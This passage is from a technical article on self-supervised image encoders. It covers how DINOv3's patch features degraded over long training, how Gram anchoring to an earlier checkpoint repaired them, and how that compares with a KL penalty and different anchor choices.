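| VISReg | Optimum (loss) | 400 | 75.7% |
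| PolarReg | Optimum (loss) | 400 | 76.7% |
| PolarReg | Optimum (loss) | 100 | 75.5% |
| LeJEPA | Optimum (loss) | 100 | 72.1% |

At 400 epochs, the EMA methods are still ahead. They also use different training signals, such as DINO's soft category labels, so we can't attribute the gap to the kind of protection. But the results show that excluding collapse from the optimum doesn't by itself produce the best features.

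### What degraded in DINOv3's long run

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a long training run that damaged one kind of feature while improving another. The model, a transformer with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained mainly on 1.7 billion curated images. Its training loss combines the DINO and iBOT losses, which use an EMA teacher, with a small term that spreads embeddings apart. The learning rate stayed constant after an initial increase so that training could continue as long as it helped.

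Such a transformer produces one vector that summarizes the image and another for each patch. Classification with the summary vector improved throughout training. Segmentation, which labels each region from the patch vectors, started getting worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. At 200,000 steps, a patch's vector was similar mainly to those of related patches nearby. By 600,000, it was also similar to those of many unrelated patches, and the patch vectors were moving closer to the summary vector. The patch vectors had lost some of the local information that distinguished them, although the model hadn't collapsed in the sense of ignoring its input.

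The remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the current model with an earlier checkpoint. Let the rows of $X_S$ be the current patch vectors of one image, rescaled to length 1, and let $X_G$ hold those of the earlier model. The added loss is

$$\left\|X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top\right\|_F^2,$$

the sum of squared differences between the two models' tables of patch similarities. If two patches had a similarity of 0.2 in the checkpoint and now have 0.8, the pair contributes $2 \times 0.6^2 = 0.72$.

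DINOv3 added this term after a million steps, when the patch features had already degraded badly. Segmentation and similar tasks improved substantially within 10,000 steps, while most image-level results changed little. Checkpoints from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked about equally well as anchors, but one from a million steps worked worse. Because this stage continued the same run, differences in architecture can't explain the improvement. However, training still used an EMA teacher, so the experiment doesn't test whether the term could replace it.

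### How the repair compares with a KL penalty

Gram anchoring and a KL penalty both penalize departures from an earlier model, and both depend on that model's quality. A KL penalty with a very large beta returns the reference policy. A very large Gram weight would still let the patch vectors rotate together, because rotation doesn't change their similarities, and it wouldn't directly constrain the summary vector. This freedom may be why the repair didn't prevent further progress on classification. Gram anchoring also has no formula for its optimum, as KL regularization does, because the targets in the rest of the loss move with the EMA teacher.

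DINOv3 also replaces its anchor with the current EMA teacher every 10,000 steps. The loss then limits change since the last replacement but not total change, as when a language model's reference is reset. Performance on one segmentation benchmark rose after these updates, presumably because training with the Gram loss had already improved the new anchor. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, keeps its anchor frozen. Its developers took a checkpoint from 200,000 steps, before the patch features had begun to degrade, and applied the Gram loss for a further 20,000 steps.

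The choice of anchor also affects what the repair preserves. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compared standard Gram anchoring with a version anchored to a DINO checkpoint. In a smaller transformer, the DINO anchor made it much easier to match corresponding patches across views. In a larger one, it made the appearance of patches easier to recover from the deep layers, with no consistent gain in matching. Similarities within one view don't determine either property, so a model can match its anchor closely and still lose local information that the Gram loss doesn't measure.
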